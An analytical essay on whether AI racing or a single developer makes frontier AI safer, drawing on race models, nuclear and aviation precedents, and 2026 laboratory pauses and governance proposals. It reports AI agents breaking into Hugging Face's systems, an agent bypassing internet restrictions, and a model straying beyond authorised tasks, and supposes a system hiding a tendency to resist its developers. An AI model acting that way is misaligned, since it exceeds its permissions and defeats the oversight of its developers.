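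In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much slower development would be without a race. In the model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's business. The table covers the period between AI that automates software work on machine learning and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field.

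| | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 | 81% |
| One rule on speed for all laboratories | 69 | 6% |
| The same rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |

The 75 per cent risk for three laboratories is an assumption taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

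By Gan's formulas, a laboratory with no rivals would choose the same pace as the common rule, because a catastrophe would destroy its own business and it discounts future profits by only 3 per cent a year. If it discounted them by 9 per cent, the risk of catastrophe would be about 12 per cent, twice as high as at 3 per cent. Even a fairly impatient monopolist is much safer than a race in this model, since it would have to discount profits by almost 100 per cent a year to move as fast as three racing laboratories.

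The whole gain comes from slower development, which gives safety research more time. Gan assumes that every laboratory, including a monopolist, uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research, so the model cannot test whether a monopolist would keep up its safety work.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competing firms release AI too early when being first brings a large advantage, but may wait too long when they can learn from their rivals' mistakes at no cost.

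*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how rivalry affects people by having pairs of participants play a race in which unsafe moves brought more money and faster progress but made a setback more likely for the winner. Falling behind led participants to make unsafe moves. Boeing was also behind when it rushed the 737 MAX. But the participants risked only a small payment, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

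### Competing laboratories in 2026

The clearest sign that competition weakens safety commitments came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

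Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the July version keeps it.

Anthropic is explaining its own decision here, and competition is a more flattering reason than cost. The promise was also less firm than it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy had allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed a lack of effective regulation as well as "heightened competition". Regulation that bound every developer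 would address both problems without creating a monopoly.

Later in the year, competing laboratories did stop some of their work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI paused training again that month after an agent got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI also shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and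 security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training.

These decisions show that a developer with strong rivals can stop. Rivalry may still have an effect, because the August pauses lasted only weeks and followed embarrassing incidents. A monopolist might have stopped for longer, or might not have stopped at all if nobody outside had learned of the problem.

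A pause by one company also does little to reduce the risk from the others. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). The race models predict this, since each firm would prefer a slower race if the others slowed too. Firms hoping to limit competition might want the same thing. An agreement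 to slow down would be hard to keep if rivals see a laboratory's most advanced work only after a delay, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its model of competing AI firms.

### Foreign rivals

If every American developer merged, the new project would still have Chinese competitors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, counts 164 leading models released in 2025, 79 by Chinese organisations and 68 by American ones. By this measure the HHI for individual developers was about 490. If all the American developers had merged, their project would have had 41 per cent of the models and the index would have risen to roughly 2,000, far from a monopoly. Model counts are a poor measure of quality, so the merged project might have had a larger lead than its share suggests. But the OECD reports that rivals have repeatedly contested leadership in model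 capabilities.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the benefit of a merger depends on the enmity between the remaining teams. If there are five teams with an enmity of 0.5, µ is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If mergers leave one American and one Chinese project with the same enmity, both choose full safety and the risk falls to zero. If enmity rises to 1 because the two governments now see the race as a contest for power, the risk is 50 per cent.

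In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say they think a single project would probably make the race with China more intense. Combining Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and give a single project more time to slow down later. But China might combine its own projects, try harder to steal the American models or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A project founded to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a long lead.

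*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in such a race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control over AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. The race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. By Gan's figures, the probability of catastrophe would be 47 per cent if fear of China limited a single project's delay to a year, compared with 6 per cent if the project could take its time.

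Most of the monopolies in the industrial record had no foreign rival trying to overtake them. Nobody abroad was trying to build reactors faster than EDF to take over France's electricity supply. The closest parallel is the submarine race between the American and Soviet navies, in which the American programme reports no reactor accident and the Soviet one had several that killed people. Foreign rivals therefore considerably weaken the case for a single national developer, but they would not weaken the case for a single worldwide project, if governments could create one.

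### What one developer would do with its freedom

The industrial record gives little reason to expect that a firm freed from competition will spend what it gains on safety. EDF shut reactors to look for cracks during an energy crisis, as the argument for monopoly predicts. But Pacific Gas and Electric spent over $100 million less on its pipelines than it had collected from customers for that work, and Soviet designers left a known fault in the RBMK reactor's control rods uncorrected for more than two years. All three had their markets to themselves. How they used that freedom depended on their managers, their regulators and the consequences they would face after an accident.

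A single AI developer would also face no scrutiny from competitors. Hadshar and Davidson note that rivals have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to seem more responsible. With only one project, fewer outside experts could expose malpractice, such as secretly training a system to be loyal to its makers. Nuclear power and aviation partly support this concern, because the regulators of TEPCO and Boeing depended heavily on the firms' own accounts of their technology. But rivals don't always expose faults, and Airbus did not discover the danger of Boeing's MCAS software before the crashes.

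Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single Western project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain they are. They put the probability that misaligned AI causes doom below 10 per cent. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the most direct economic model of a sole AI provider. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for the damage. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by training the model on more examples, but only the provider's training helps every agency.

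Competition leads each agency to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency wins sales from the others when its own costs fall. The sole provider may spend too little. Suppose it could spend 10 million dollars to prevent accidents that would cost each of five agencies 3 million. The agencies would gain 15 million, but if the provider could recover only half of that through its fees, it would receive 7.5 million and wouldn't do the work.

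Stronger competition can also reduce total safety spending, since agencies with thin margins have less to gain from preventing accidents. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum raises safety spending but might drive the provider out of the market if it were too strict. Tsoy's model assumes a single provider, so it can't be used to test whether several would do better. It also covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not the catastrophic risks that are the main reason people propose a single developer.

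*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which the developers are ordinary companies, investors worldwide can buy their shares, and a host government sets the rules. Bostrom describes versions with one company and with several, and doesn't choose between them. He notes that when several compete, a rival may develop a harmful product that one company refuses to develop, which is an argument for having one company or very few. In the one-company version, the government could subsidise the company, hold back its competitors and waive competition law, but it would keep the power to stop development until the company met safety standards.

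The government would then be both promoter and regulator, like the Japanese ministry that encouraged nuclear power while an agency within it inspected the reactors. Bostrom also wants the government to promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, so that investors feel safe. If the government kept these promises, it could still stop a dangerous model, but it would have fewer ways to punish the company for building one.

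### Catastrophes that happen only once

Most of the evidence on market structure and safety comes from accidents that happen repeatedly. American railroads had thousands a year, and Hausman counted shutdowns and fires at reactors, not meltdowns. The worst AI accident might happen only once, because people may be unable to regain control of an AI system once they lose it.

Other industries learned from their disasters. The Soviet Union altered its RBMK reactors after Chernobyl, and EDF's record since 1980 followed two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent. AI developers could not count on a second chance, whether there were one or several. The main safety argument for competition is that firms would lose customers after an accident, but that threat would mean little if the accident destroyed the market.

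This difference favours a single developer, because each additional developer may add its own chance of catastrophe. If three developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing one, the combined risk is about 14 per cent. A single developer could therefore be almost three times as dangerous as any of the three without raising the total risk. The advantage shrinks if the three would all make the same mistake, since their risks would then overlap, or if the single developer trains as many dangerous systems as the three would have.

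AI also has smaller accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, that may serve as precursors. But the NRC can estimate how close a pump failure came to melting a reactor core because engineers know how the core would melt. Nobody has a comparable understanding of the steps from a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe, so a drop in incidents at one developer would be weak evidence that its worst risk had fallen.

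### New regulators

The best results in the industrial record depended on experienced regulators. Hausman wrote that the safety gains at American reactors relied heavily on a strong regulator, and Finland made the same type of Soviet reactor safer by demanding more. AI has no similar regulators, and Hadshar and Davidson describe the regulation of catastrophic AI risk as an "embryonic" field. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, requires internal controls and outside audits but is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

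A new regulator may find it easier to oversee fewer companies. Chinese authorities found large mines easier to inspect than thousands of small ones, and after 1978 the FAA had too few inspectors for all the new airlines. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so overseeing one instead of five would save a regulator little time, and the regulator would lose the chance to compare them. The lack of a mature regulator is therefore a stronger argument against a single developer than against several. It also makes the good record of American airlines and reactors under competition a poor guide to AI companies, because that record depended on regulation too.

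### Safety that doesn't pay

Competitive owners of American reactors had a financial reason to prevent faults, since an idle reactor could cost them more than a million dollars a day. AI developers have a similar reason to do some safety work. A company that wants to sell an AI agent has to stop it from deleting customers' files or ignoring instructions. The model that OpenAI shelved had a fault of this kind.

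Other dangers might not affect sales until it is too late. A system could work well for customers while concealing a tendency to resist its developers, just as acid corroded the reactor lid at Davis-Besse for years without interrupting production. The finding that divestiture did not harm safety, and may have improved it, is therefore weak evidence that competition would reduce these dangers. But a monopolist would have no commercial reason to look for them either, so this is not an argument for monopoly.

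Opinions differ on how much of the danger falls into each group. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a worldwide monopoly. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to align AI with human wishes. If so, the nuclear evidence applies better, and there is less reason to give up competition.

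### A treaty instead of a shareholder

Forethought's project would differ from most monopolies in the record because several governments would own it. It is based on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The members would ban large training runs outside the project unless it gave permission, which would give it "breathing space" to slow down or pause for months at a time. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and the other founding members 15 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but releasing a model would need two thirds.

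With these shares, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone and block any major one, but it could not release a model without other members' support. The founders could also disable the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. This would be a stronger outside check than the Soviet nuclear industry, TEPCO or Boeing ever faced.

But the project would still be under pressure to earn money. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, and countries outside the project would also get a share if they followed its rules. Governments with a stake in its income might hesitate to stop it, as France risks losing money whenever its regulator stops an EDF reactor. State enterprises in the record also had targets other than profit. Soviet power stations had no shareholders, but they still put electricity production ahead of safety.

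The US Navy's reactor programme is the best precedent for a safe operator that sells nothing, but it belongs to one government and has a single chain of command. No international body has run a hazardous technology race on behalf of its members, so the industrial record is no evidence for or against the claim that a treaty would make a monopoly careful. The lack of a purely commercial owner is at most a modest point in favour of a single developer, if its member states could in practice vote to stop it.
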